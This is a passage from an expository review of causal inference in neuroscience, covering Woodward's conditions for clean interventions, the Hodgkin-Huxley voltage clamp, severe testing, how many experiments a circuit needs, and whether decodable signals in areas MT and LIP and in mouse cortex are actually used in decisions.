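Extra hidden variables helped the decoder work under new protocols, but the learned dynamics still did not match the true equations. The models gave almost exactly the right value of m at each moment but described poorly how m changes. When Zang and colleagues rewrote the true equations in other coordinates and ran the same test on them, the rate of change of m scored at least 0.970, so the test can detect the right dynamics.

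One reason for the gap is that a small error in a fast gate means a large error in its rate of change. By the equation above, an error of e in the gate changes the rate by e/τ. An error of 0.01 therefore changes the rate by 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 milliseconds, and by 0.05 per millisecond if τ is 0.2 milliseconds. The learned dynamics have their own error, which may add to this one or partly cancel it. The high scores for m are also less impressive than they look, because the voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976.

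These models were not observationally equivalent to the true equations. With three hidden variables, their typical error in predicting the electrical response was about 45% of the response's standard deviation. A better fit would not necessarily have made their dynamics more accurate, however. The strongest predictor in the study, a different type of network, scored 0.993 for the value of m but only 0.406 for its rate of change.

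The training data came from interventions, since the simulated experimenter controlled the current or the voltage, but the experimenter never set the gates directly. Even many interventions on one variable may not identify the mechanism behind another.

### Random wiring and low-dimensional activity

Theories of neural circuits often aim to explain a summary of the activity instead of every detail, and many mechanisms may share the same summary. One popular summary is dimensionality. When researchers record hundreds of neurons at once, the neurons usually vary together in a few patterns. A standard way to count the patterns, called the participation ratio, is

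D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one pattern. Two patterns with equal variance give D = 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give D = 100/82, or about 1.2.

Some neuroscientists have taken low-dimensional neural activity as evidence that a circuit is specially organised for its task. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) compared a network of 800 randomly connected units with recordings from the motor areas of monkeys reaching in eight directions. Once they allowed for the short duration of a reach, the random network's activity was as low-dimensional as the monkeys'.

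The match mostly reflects how short the recordings were. Let D∞ be the dimensionality that a network would show in an endless recording, T the length of the actual recording, and τ roughly the time over which the network's activity stays correlated with itself. When T is much longer than τ, the result of Zhao and colleagues amounts to

D ≈ 1 / (1/D∞ + τ/T).

A reach lasts about a second and τ is often about a tenth of a second, so T/τ is about 10. A network that would eventually explore 100 dimensions then shows about 9, and one that would explore 30 shows about 7.5. Even neurons with no connections at all would show about 10. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not conclude that motor cortex is wired at random, only that current measurements of dimensionality cannot tell random wiring from organised wiring. (Their network did fail to match the data over times shorter than τ, which they attribute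 to details of single neurons that the model omits.)

They suggest more discriminating measurements. For example, they predict that as the input to a random network grows, the dimensionality of its fluctuations over a long recording should first rise by up to about 50% and then fall. They also predict that the patterns of fluctuation can differ greatly between two behavioural situations even when average activity is similar. A circuit that violated these predictions would have some organisation that the random network lacks.

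### Ruling out the wrong models

A model can predict well without the right mechanism as long as the relations among its variables stay as they were in the recordings. In the simulated fish, past activity in the late pretectum was a good substitute for visual input while the patterns of motion were familiar. In Harris's simulations, the neurons predicted the behaviour only within a single session, because the drifts would be different in a new one. Held-out data from the same conditions contain the same misleading relations, so testing a model on them does not expose such errors.

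More varied conditions help, since a relation that holds by accident in one condition may fail in another. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore recommend judging models mainly on perturbations or on kinds of stimulus absent from the training data. But a model can do much better than others on a new stimulus without having a more accurate circuit. Among the 50 best programs from their search without wiring information, errors on the fourth pattern, which was new, varied widely, with the middle half between 0.006 and 0.023. The errors in their connections were almost identical, with the middle half between 7.55 and 7.73.

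Wiring data rule out many rival models, because a model cannot use a connection that the brain lacks. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that researchers have produced several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain and are checking diagrams of whole zebrafish larva brains. But they say it is exceptionally rare to have both wiring and activity data from the same animal, and most wiring diagrams lack the molecular detail needed to work out what each connection does. The simulated fish suggests that activity data can supply some of the missing information, though only under ideal conditions, with a complete record of every unit in the model.

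Without a wiring diagram, researchers can assume that most possible connections are absent and try to identify the few that exist. In simulated data, Sachdeva and colleagues found that this removed the systematic errors when those connections were identified accurately. Adding a term for unrecorded activity was not enough by itself, and neither was a general preference for few connections.

Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network with a simple input and recording it while it is still far from its usual state, which could reduce the bias towards false connections. They suggest that simple correlations in such data could reveal the wiring better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are affected by systematic errors*, 2020). The suppressing input is an intervention, though it need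 not target any particular connection.

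## What counts as an intervention, and what makes a test severe

An experimenter can suppress a whole network, cut out a piece of cortex or overwrite a single number in a computer program. These are all interventions, but some give better evidence than others. The third premise of the argument is that an intervention can separate rival theories because it cuts a part off from its usual causes. A real drug or electrode may cut the part off only partly, and may have other effects.

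### Four conditions on an ideal intervention

The philosopher James Woodward set out four conditions for a clean intervention, which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. He always defines an intervention on one variable, X, with respect to another, Y. For example, X can be the activity of a cluster of cells and Y an animal's choice between left and right. The intervention, I, is then whatever the experimenter does to the cells, such as shining a light on them after making them light-sensitive with optogenetics.

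I must be the only cause of X. A weak light breaks this condition because it adds to the cells' usual input without replacing it. Under the earlier theory, the cells merely copy a signal, U, which is on in half of the trials and makes rightward choices more likely (90%, against 10% when U is off). The light brings the cells close to threshold, so they fire whenever U is on but still never fire when it is off. Among the lit trials in which the cells fire, the animal goes right 90% of the time, because U is on in all of them and again confounds firing with choice. The experimenter can avoid this error by switching the light on at random and sorting the trials by whether the light was on, not by whether the cells fired. The animal then goes right in 50% of trials both with and without the light, which correctly suggests that the cells have no effect.

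An intervention I on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. In a drug trial, swallowing a pill may help patients recover even if the drug in it does nothing. Brain surgery has a similar problem. Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021) explain in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* that a toxic injection kills the cells of the target area, whereas cutting or sucking the area out also damages fibres that pass through it between other areas. If an animal fails a task after such an operation, the cause may be the damaged fibres rather than the lost cells. Choosing at random which animals to operate on doesn't help, because the surgery damages the fibres in every animal that undergoes it.

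The intervention, I, must not have a cause that affects the outcome, Y, by another route. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an experimenter sets the dial of a barometer by hand, but looks up the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The dial will still predict the weather without affecting it. A neuroscientist who switches on the light whenever the animal looks alert makes the same mistake, since alertness affects both the outcome and the choice of when to use the light. Choosing at random which trials get the light solves this. Researchers can't randomise strokes, and the disease that blocked one blood vessel may have harmed other parts of the brain too.

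Finally, the intervention I must leave the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. An experimenter who records 200 normal trials and then silences the cells for the next 200 breaks this condition if the animal works for water and is no longer thirsty by the second half. Permanent damage raises a subtler problem, because the brain can reorganise afterwards. Klink and colleagues describe two monkeys in which coordination among frontal areas broke down after damage to the left prefrontal cortex, then returned almost to normal within eight weeks. The condition technically allows reorganisation caused by the loss of X, because it lies on a path through X. But a test at eight weeks measures how the animal manages without the area, which may differ from what the area contributed before the damage.

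All four conditions are causal claims, so an experimenter needs some causal knowledge in order to intervene cleanly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody can use interventions to define causation in non-causal terms. This circularity matters less for testing, because an experimenter can find out what a light does to a cell without knowing whether the cell drives a choice. The experimenter can record the cells while the light is on, and can shine the same light on animals whose cells lack the light-sensitive channels. If those animals change their choices too, the light is affecting behaviour by another route. An intervention still requires assumptions, but they are often about a tool rather than the whole brain, which makes them easier to check.

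### Ways of changing a neural system

Removal and silencing both reduce a part's activity to zero. Removal is permanent, so experimenters compare the animal with itself weeks earlier or with other animals. Silencing with drugs or light is temporary. With light, an experimenter can alternate silenced and normal trials within minutes, which makes it much easier to keep everything else equal.

In Woodward's framework, the effect of a change in X from x to x′ is the difference between the resulting values of Y in a given set of background circumstances. Those circumstances matter in neural circuits. If a neuron fires only when both of its inputs are active, silencing one input makes no difference while the other is inactive. Silencing that has no effect in an easy task may therefore still have one in a hard task. The state of the brain matters too. Klink and colleagues note that it can take a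 significantly stronger stimulus to measurably activate an anaesthetised brain than an awake one.

Stimulation raises neural activity with electric current, light or ultrasound, or in people with magnetic pulses through the skull. Methods that need no surgery tend to affect broad regions. The precise methods are invasive, so researchers use them only in animals and, under restricted circumstances, in neurosurgery patients. Stimulation usually adds to the cells' existing activity rather than setting it to a chosen level.

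Clamping forces a variable to a chosen value and holds it there, so it comes closest to do(X = x). Experimenters can clamp the voltage of a single cell, but clamping the firing of a population is much harder. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that causal claims about such variables are a matter of degree, depending on how fully the experimenter controls them. Clamping is trivial in an artificial network. A researcher who overwrites an activation with a randomly chosen value meets all four of Woodward's conditions by construction, because the program changes only that activation and whatever it affects downstream.

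An experimenter can also impose a pattern of activity on many units at once. Jazayeri and Afraz compare this to studying a clock. A Martian who could move every atom separately would learn little about how the clock works by moving atoms at random, and more by turning a whole cogwheel. In the brain, the equivalent of a cogwheel is a set of neurons whose activity varies together. Suppose two neurons always fire at similar rates during a task. Raising both rates together produces a combination that occurs naturally, whereas raising one and lowering the other produces a combination that never does. Jazayeri and Afraz call the first change "on-manifold" and the second "off-manifold", where the manifold is the set of activity patterns the neurons naturally produce.

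They add that a pattern which is natural for the chosen neurons is still unnatural for the brain as a whole, because it breaks the usual relation between those neurons and all the others. This can't be avoided, because breaking that relation is what cuts the neurons off from their usual causes.

### What a tuning curve shows

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against some feature of a stimulus, such as the direction in which a pattern moves. Because the experimenter chooses the direction at random, the curve shows a causal effect of the stimulus on the neuron. It doesn't show whether the animal uses the neuron to judge direction.

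But, as with the marmoset judging sounds, the experimenter set only the stimulus. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second when the pattern moves right and 10 times when it moves left. The tuning curve would be the same whether the neuron's output fibre led to the areas that determine the choice or to an area that only adjusts the pupils. The moving pattern fails two conditions for an intervention on the neuron with respect to the choice, because it is not the only cause of the neuron's firing and it also affects the choice through many other neurons.

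Jazayeri and Afraz give an example in which the mistake is obvious. An experimenter could design a task that establishes a causal link between a looming threat and the firing of motor neurons, which make muscles contract. Nobody would conclude that motor neurons detect threats, because there are many steps between the threat and the muscle, and the experiment doesn't show what each step does.

A randomised stimulus does establish a causal role in one special case, when every route from the stimulus to the behaviour runs through the cells being studied. All visual signals leave the eye through the retina's output cells, so if changing a picture changes an animal's choice, those cells as a group must have contributed to the choice. This inference relies on anatomy, however, and few groups of cells deeper in the brain are the only route from a stimulus to a behaviour.

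### The voltage clamp

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which Zang and colleagues used to test fitted models, came from an intervention that broke a feedback loop. When the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane rises past a threshold, the membrane becomes more permeable to sodium. Sodium ions are positively charged, so their inflow raises the voltage further, which increases the permeability again. The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (2022) calls this the Hodgkin cycle. If nothing checked it, the voltage would climb faster and faster to about +46 millivolts, the level at which there is no net flow of sodium across the membrane.

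In an undisturbed spike, voltage and permeability change together within a few thousandths of a second, and each affects the other. The voltage also passes through each level twice. At −20 millivolts, the net current is inward as the voltage rises and outward as it falls. A recording of the spike therefore cannot show how any particular voltage affects the membrane, or how much of the change is due to elapsed time.

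*The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that testing the sodium theory required measuring the current at a series of constant voltages. George Marmont, working in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the war, began to build a device that could do this, the voltage clamp. An amplifier monitors the fibre's voltage and injects whatever current will keep it at the chosen value. The membrane's permeability then no longer affects the voltage, though the voltage still affects the permeability. In the causal graph, the clamp removes only the arrow into the voltage. The clamp also measures the current through the membrane's channels, because the injected current must be equal and opposite to it. *Xolotl*, a paper on simulating neurons, uses this point to explain the method.

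When Hodgkin visited Cole's laboratory in the spring of 1948, he noticed that the current in the early recordings started too late to fit Huxley's earlier simulations of the spike. The two of them guessed that the electronics were too slow. While a clamp lags, the fibre's own currents still help to set the voltage, so the clamp is not yet the only cause of the voltage.

With a better clamp, they could step the voltage from its resting value of −65 millivolts to, say, −10 and hold it there. After a very brief surge as the membrane charged, current flowed inward for about 1.5 milliseconds and then outward for as long as the step lasted. Because the voltage was held constant, the reversal had to come from changes in the membrane over time. They then changed the sodium concentration outside the fibre to work out how much of the current sodium carried (Sterratt, *The Hodgkin–Huxley Model of the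 Action Potential*). Sodium carried the early inward current, and potassium carried the lasting outward current. So a rise in voltage lets sodium in quickly but briefly, and lets potassium out more slowly.

*Spark or Sound* describes these experiments as a test of whether the changes in permeability are both necessary and sufficient for the spike. A clamped fibre can't produce a spike, because its voltage can't move, so Hodgkin and Huxley had to test sufficiency by calculating what would happen when voltage and permeability could affect each other again. In the opening paper of the 1952 series, Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952) said that the last paper would calculate the shape and speed of the spike from the earlier results. According to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, the model also accurately described the spike's threshold and the period after a spike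 when the fibre is hard to excite again. This is better evidence than a close fit to recorded spikes would have been, because the equations came from fibres that were not spiking. But the clamp controlled only the voltage, so the gates in the equations remained an inference.

### What makes a test severe

The fourth premise, that a rigorous test is one a false theory would probably fail, comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper argued that a theory deserves little credit for agreeing with facts everyone expected, and a lot for passing a test of a prediction that would be improbable without the theory. Deborah Mayo moved the emphasis from the prediction to the whole testing procedure. On her account, a claim passes a severe test if the data fit it and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

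Hodgkin and Katz had already tested the sodium theory in this way before the clamp experiments. If sodium flowing in produces the spike, then changing the sodium outside should change the spike's peak by about

58 × log₁₀(new concentration / normal concentration) millivolts.

Halving the sodium should lower the peak by about 17 millivolts, according to the formula. The experimenters tried 33%, 50% and 71% of the normal concentration, and the formula worked except when sodium was low. But an abnormal solution could also shrink the spike by harming the fibre, so a smaller spike was not very surprising even if the theory was false. They then raised the sodium above normal, and the spikes grew. The Physiological Society points out that abnormal solutions were unlikely to enlarge a spike, and that the fibres were probably deteriorating during the experiment, which would have made an increase harder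 to obtain. The increase was the more severe test because damage to the fibre, the obvious rival explanation, would have made the spikes smaller.

The same reasoning applies to the cells that fire before an animal chooses right. Let T be the theory that these cells drive the choice, and R the rival theory that they only receive a copy of the decision. Suppose that silencing the cells would impair the choice with probability 0.8 if T is true and 0.1 if R is true. (The probability under R is above zero because the procedure might disturb the animal in other ways.) The probability of a result under one theory, divided by its probability under the other, measures how strongly the result favours the first theory.

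| Result | Probability if T is true | Probability if R is true | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and choice correlate in recordings | the same as under R | the same as under T | neither |
| Silencing impairs the choice | 0.8 | 0.1 | T by 8 to 1 |
| Silencing does not impair it | 0.2 | 0.9 | R by 4.5 to 1 |
| No impairment, when other cells may compensate | 0.6 | 0.9 | R by 1.5 to 1 |

A researcher who starts out thinking T and R equally likely should be 89% confident in T after seeing an impairment, but only 18% after seeing none. The correlation leaves T and R equally likely, no matter how many trials the researcher records.

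The last row shows the case where other cells sometimes take over, which lowers the chance of an impairment under T from 0.8 to 0.4. If silencing then causes no impairment, confidence in T drops only to 40%. An impairment would still favour T by 4 to 1. Compensation therefore makes a negative result much less informative, while a positive result remains fairly informative.

These ratios compare only two theories, whereas Mayo's definition covers *every* way T could be false. Suppose the drug spreads to a neighbouring area and makes the animal clumsy, and that this alone would impair the choice with probability 0.7. An impairment would then favour T over this explanation by only 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.1 to 1. Repeating the experiment with the same drug would not help much, because the drug would spread again, but testing a more specific prediction would. If the silenced cells favour rightward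 choices, T predicts that the animal will choose right less often, whereas clumsiness should impair choices in both directions.

Not every perturbation is a severe test, and a recording can be one, for example if it could have shown that the cells fired only after the movement.

### How many experiments a circuit needs

T and R disagree about a single arrow, but a circuit contains a great many. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find all the arrows among N variables. If the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, the answer in the worst case is N − 1. If the experimenter can randomise any number of them at once, independently of one another, it falls to

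⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so for N = 302 the two figures are 301 experiments and 9.

The saving is possible because one experiment tests many pairs at once. For two neurons, A and B, randomising A while observing B shows whether A directly affects B. If it doesn't, B may still directly affect A, so the pair needs another test. That test can either randomise B while observing A, or observe both without randomising either to see whether they are connected at all. Randomising both in the same experiment gives no information about the link between them.

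An experimenter can give each of the 302 neurons a different string of nine 0s and 1s, leaving out the string of nine 1s. The first experiment randomises every neuron whose string has a 1 in first place, the second randomises every neuron with a 1 in second place, and so on. Any two strings differ in at least one place, so for any pair of neurons, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other. The same nine experiments also provide the second test, because some other experiment either reverses the roles or leaves both neurons alone.

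To separate the pairs so efficiently, the experimenter has to set about half of the worm's neurons to random values at once, which would put the animal in states it never normally enters. If each experiment can set at most 16 neurons, the formula Eberhardt and colleagues give for such cases yields about 56 experiments.

Eberhardt and colleagues also make demanding assumptions: that there are no unmeasured common causes, no selection bias and no feedback loops, and that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, which in practice would take unlimited data. Recording every neuron, as researchers can in the worm, helps to meet the first assumption. The assumption about feedback fails in any brain with loops, unless one treats each neuron at each moment as a separate variable, which makes N far larger than 302. Eberhardt and colleagues call their figures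 the lowest worst-case bounds, useful for judging how efficient a practical strategy is. For systems with hidden variables, they only conjecture that N experiments are enough when each intervenes on one variable, or 2 log₂ N when each can intervene on several.

### What interventions leave undecided

When some variables are hidden, some causal questions can't be answered even by every possible experiment on the recorded ones. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, consider an experimenter who can record the value each visible variable would have taken and then force it to a different one. They assume that there are no causal loops and that the variables have a known order in time and finitely many possible values. Even this experimenter cannot distinguish a direct effect of A on B from an effect that passes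 through a hidden cell. Nor can the experimenter detect a hidden cell that drives A and B if another hidden cell drives A, B and C, because the second cell could account for all of the first one's effects.

An experimenter who can only silence neurons, and never excite them, can in principle determine as much about the causal structure as the ideal experimenter can. This requires a separate experiment for every possible combination of the recorded neurons. For ten neurons, that means 1,024 conditions, including the one in which the experimenter silences none.

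The experimenter also has to compare results across conditions. Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, always fire together. On one theory, a single hidden cell drives all three. On another, a hidden cell drives A and C, A drives B, and a second hidden cell can drive B and C. Either theory can explain the recordings. Now the experimenter forces A to fire or stay silent, and B and C still always agree with each other. This result alone also fits both theories, since the second hidden cell could be driving B and C. But under the second theory, the original recordings imply that B copies A. B should then have followed A during the intervention while C did not, so B and C should sometimes have disagreed. Only the theory of a single hidden cell fits both sets of data. Ansanelli and colleagues use a similar case to correct an earlier claim that experiments of this kind could not separate such structures.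 That claim was based on treating each condition on its own.

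## Brain activity that carries information without being used

A variable is decodable from a group of cells if someone can predict it better than chance from recordings of the cells. The group has a causal role in a behaviour if changing its activity would change the behaviour. Researchers can predict a choice as well from cells that receive a copy of the decision as from the cells that made it, so decodability alone is weak evidence of a causal role. For a few brain areas, researchers have also tested whether the animal uses the information they can decode.

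A standard measure of decodability is choice probability. An experimenter shows an animal the same ambiguous stimulus many times and compares trials that ended in different choices. The choice probability is the chance that a cell fired more on a random trial with its preferred choice than on a random trial with the other choice, so 0.5 means no relation. A value above 0.5 in a sensory cell could mean that random fluctuations in the cell's firing influence the animal's choice. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* points out that it could also come from top-down signals, which travel back to sensory areas from areas closer to the decision. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes an attempt to separate these explanations in four monkeys by measuring choice-related signals before and after silencing the local cells, since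 a signal that persists when those cells have stopped firing must have another source.

### Stimulating the motion area

The best-known example of decodable activity that animals do use is in area MT, a region of visual cortex where more than 90% of cells each respond best to a particular direction of motion. Neighbouring cells respond best to similar directions, so a fine electrode can excite a cluster that mostly signals one direction, such as upward.

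Newsome, Britten and colleagues (*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, 1990) trained rhesus monkeys to report which way dots were moving in a flickering patch. Some of the dots moved together and the rest jumped about at random. The monkey reported the shared direction by looking at one of two lights. Lowering the percentage of dots that moved together made the task harder.

They first recorded 60 MT cells in two monkeys and calculated how well an observer could do the task by comparing one cell's spikes with those of an imaginary cell that preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the cells, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. Using one particular cell, the observer would have been right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% to do as well. Single cells therefore carried enough information to explain the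 monkeys' performance, but the monkeys might have been relying on other cells.

To find out, the experimenters tested 62 sites in three monkeys, passing a current of 10 microamps through the electrode on a random half of the trials while the dots were on the screen. Choices shifted significantly at 30 sites, and at 29 of those they shifted towards the direction the stimulated cells preferred. If the current had merely disturbed the animals, making shifts in either direction equally likely, the chance of at least 29 of the 30 shifts being towards the preferred direction would be about 3 in 100 million. In two of the experiments, the current had the same effect on choices as raising the share of dots moving together by 7.7 and 20.1 percentage points.

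Other explanations do not easily fit the detailed results. At two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart with opposite preferred directions, the current biased choices in opposite directions. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not cover, the effect shrank greatly or vanished. The current was also unlikely to be moving the eyes towards one light, because the preferred direction corresponded to different eye movements in different experiments.

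Later work supports the idea that the current acts like extra motion. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that MT stimulation speeds decisions for the preferred direction and slows decisions against it. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review, describes a version of the task in which monkeys could sometimes take a small, certain reward instead of choosing a direction. The current changed their confidence much as a real change in the dots' motion would have, with a little added noise. If it had simply confused them, they should have taken the certain reward more often than they did.

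The experiments show that activity starting in MT can change what a monkey reports about motion. They don't show that MT works alone, since excitation may have spread through synapses to other areas. They also don't show that all motion perception depends on MT, since Newsome and colleagues deliberately chose a display that suited MT cells. The evidence from damage to MT is similar. Killing 2 to 3 square millimetres of it with a toxin raised a monkey's motion thresholds three- to eightfold in the opposite half of the visual field, but didn't impair the monkey's ability to see faint stationary patterns. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, recovered only partly.

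### The dispute over area LIP

The role of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is less certain. An LIP cell fires when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. If one of the two choice targets is in that place, the cell's firing climbs as the monkey judges the dots and evidence for that target builds up. It climbs faster when the motion is stronger, but just before the eyes move towards the target, the firing reaches about the same level whatever the strength of the motion. This looks like a running total of the evidence, but an area that only received a copy of the total would show the same activity.

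In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated 24 LIP sites in two monkeys on a random half of trials. The monkeys could answer whenever they were ready. Stimulation made them choose the target in the cells' field slightly more often and more quickly, and slowed their choices of the other target. The table gives each effect as the change in motion strength that would have produced it.

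| Effect of stimulating LIP | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the cells' target | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Faster choices of the cells' target | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Slower choices of the other target | 7.7% | 1.6% |

This current did not change the monkeys' reaction times when they only had to look at a single target, which suggests that the current affected the decision rather than the eye movement.

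It may seem odd that LIP had a weaker effect on choices than MT if it lies closer to the decision. Hanks and colleagues explain this with a model in which a running total x starts at 0 and changes by a random amount in each moment. The average change is proportional to the strength of the motion. The monkey decides when x reaches +A or −A. Stimulating MT fits the model best as extra motion (9.3% in monkey B), which adds to x at every moment. Stimulating LIP fits best as a single head start of x₀, equal to 16.9% of A in the same monkey. If the dots have no net direction, the chance of reaching +A first is

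(A + x₀) / 2A,

so the head start raises it from 50% to about 58%. With the fitted values for MT, the extra motion would raise it to about 67%.

The size of the head start is also plausible. In earlier recordings from monkey B, LIP activity rose by 27 spikes per second between the start and end of a decision, so an extra 5 spikes per second would be a head start of 18.5%. Hanks and colleagues call this calculation speculative because they had to assume that the current excites LIP cells as much as MT cells.

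The experiment shows that extra activity in LIP can bias a decision, but not that monkeys need LIP to decide. Hanks and colleagues also could not rule out that the current travelled backwards along incoming fibres and excited the areas they came from, which would explain some of the effect without LIP's own output.

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested whether rhesus monkeys need the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and the middle temporal area (MT) to judge motion, by temporarily silencing each area with a drug. In recordings, LIP activity correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices and MT activity only weakly. Yet silencing MT severely impaired their judgements, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them, so correlation was not a good guide to causal role here. The drug was evidently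 working in LIP, because it changed which target the monkeys picked when they were free to choose either. According to UT Austin's *Dr. Alex Huk publishes in Nature*, decision-related signals do not always appear to be critical for a decision and may reflect secondary processes.

This result counts against the theory that monkeys need an intact LIP on both sides of the brain to judge motion. It is weaker evidence about whether LIP normally contributes, because other cells might have taken over. Katz and colleagues replied that the lack of effect was stable across trials and sessions, which is evidence against a gradual takeover but not an immediate one.

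Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions*, suspected that the earlier work had tested whether LIP helps the monkey decide where to look, rather than what it is looking at. They also silenced LIP temporarily, but varied whether the moving dots or the response targets were in the affected half of the visual field. Silencing impaired decisions in both arrangements, especially when the dots were on the affected side. A null result with the dots elsewhere therefore doesn't rule out a role in evaluating them. An impairment with the dots on the affected side still doesn't establish that LIP adds up evidence, because silencing LIP could have weakened attention to that side.

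Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys. Two monkeys judged which direction dots moved, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Before the silencing, the experimenters mapped the LIP cells that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement. These cells covered a wide area, so the experimenters inactivated about 1.5 times the volume that earlier studies had.

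In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias then faded, usually over a few hundred trials, and had almost disappeared by trial 500. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received the drug muscimol. In the fourth monkey, the experimenters had used a virus to give the targeted cells an inhibitory receptor, which they switched on with the drug clozapine. This monkey's bias depended strongly on the dose.

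The silenced cells stayed silent throughout, so the monkeys' improvement did not come from the drug wearing off. In a simple test at the end of their sessions, two of the monkeys chose between treats on the left and right, and they still strongly preferred the unaffected side. They had therefore compensated in the trained task but not in general.

Averaging over a long session could hide this effect. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero over 500 trials, its average over 1,000 trials is 5 points. But averaging can't fully explain why Katz and colleagues found nothing, since they looked for changes across trials. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections left many relevant cells active, which could have made the effect smaller and the compensation faster. They also suggest that the more conspicuous motion in Katz's displays may have let monkeys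 decide without adding up evidence over time. Both explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them by changing only the injection volume or only the display.

A bias against one side also doesn't show that LIP adds up evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues liken the bias to the effect of making one target less likely to be correct or less valuable. If evidence were added up only in LIP, silencing it should also have made the monkeys worse at telling the directions apart, but changes in sensitivity were inconsistent. Their explanation is that LIP in the other hemisphere also carries the evidence for both choices. If so, silencing LIP in one hemisphere cannot severely test the theory.

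The dispute has therefore narrowed. The idea that LIP merely reflects decisions made elsewhere is hard to reconcile with the effects of stimulation and the early effects of silencing. But monkeys don't need LIP for at least some motion tasks, especially once they have had time to adjust, and its exact contribution is unsettled. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that silencing LIP reduces eye movements to the affected side when monkeys choose freely, which is consistent with LIP helping to select where to look.

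*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* reports newer, more detailed recordings from 3,566 LIP cells in two monkeys that made one eye movement to report that they had decided and a second to report what they had decided. This task separates two signals that earlier tasks had mixed, but showing which of them the monkey uses would require intervening on each. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* combines recording in LIP with silencing of the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in eye movements. Silencing the colliculus raised the amount of evidence the monkeys needed before committing, so this area, which receives signals from LIP, may end the decision.

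### Widespread signals in the mouse

In mice, experimenters can compare the activity of sites across much of the cortex with their causal roles. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) trained mice to compare the contrast of two images and turn a wheel to report their choice. They imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex, recorded individual cells with electrodes, and used light to silence one small site at a time.

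Signals related to the mouse's movement appeared across the whole imaged surface. Signals related to the images appeared mainly in visual cortex and secondary motor cortex, a frontal area, and silencing a site biased the mouse's choices only if the site was in one of those two regions. The effect was larger at sites that carried more information about the images, and greatest when that information peaked. Stimulus-related activity was therefore a good predictor of where silencing would affect choices, whereas relying on movement-related activity would have greatly overestimated how much of the cortex was involved.

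The other areas may still contribute. Silencing one small site cannot reveal a contribution that many sites share, and the experiment did not test areas below the cortex. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* mentions another rodent study, in which silencing cells in posterior parietal cortex changed free choices but not perceptual judgements, even though the cells' activity correlated with the decision.

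As recordings have grown, it has become more pressing to know which activity matters. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) reported recordings by 12 laboratories from 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to report where an image had appeared. Signals about the image began in the classical visual areas and later appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried signals about the choice. Activity related to the upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere.

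A signal that appears in almost every brain area does little to identify the areas that help produce a choice. Suppose choices can be decoded from every area that helps produce them and from 90% of the areas that do not. Decoding would then be only about 1.1 times as likely to succeed in an area that helps produce choices as in one that does not. The map does rule out some theories, such as one in which only a few areas receive information about the movement. But it was made by recording brain activity without changing it, so it cannot show whether removing any of these signals would change the mouse's behaviour.

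### Comparing errors trial by trial

Recordings can provide better evidence that the brain uses information than the mere fact that it can be decoded. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose looking for *intersection information*, the information about the stimulus that the brain also uses to make a choice.

An experimenter may be able to decode both the stimulus and the choice from the same cells even when the animal doesn't use the stimulus information to choose. Suppose an animal must go left for a green light and right for a blue one, and two of its cells, A and B, both fire early for green and late for blue. The experimenter, knowing when the light came on, can add the two firing times to work out the colour. The circuit that receives the spikes has no access to the starting time, so it can respond only to which cell fired first.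 If the animal goes left whenever A fires before B, and that order doesn't depend on the colour, then the order predicts the choice but the colour information has no effect on it.

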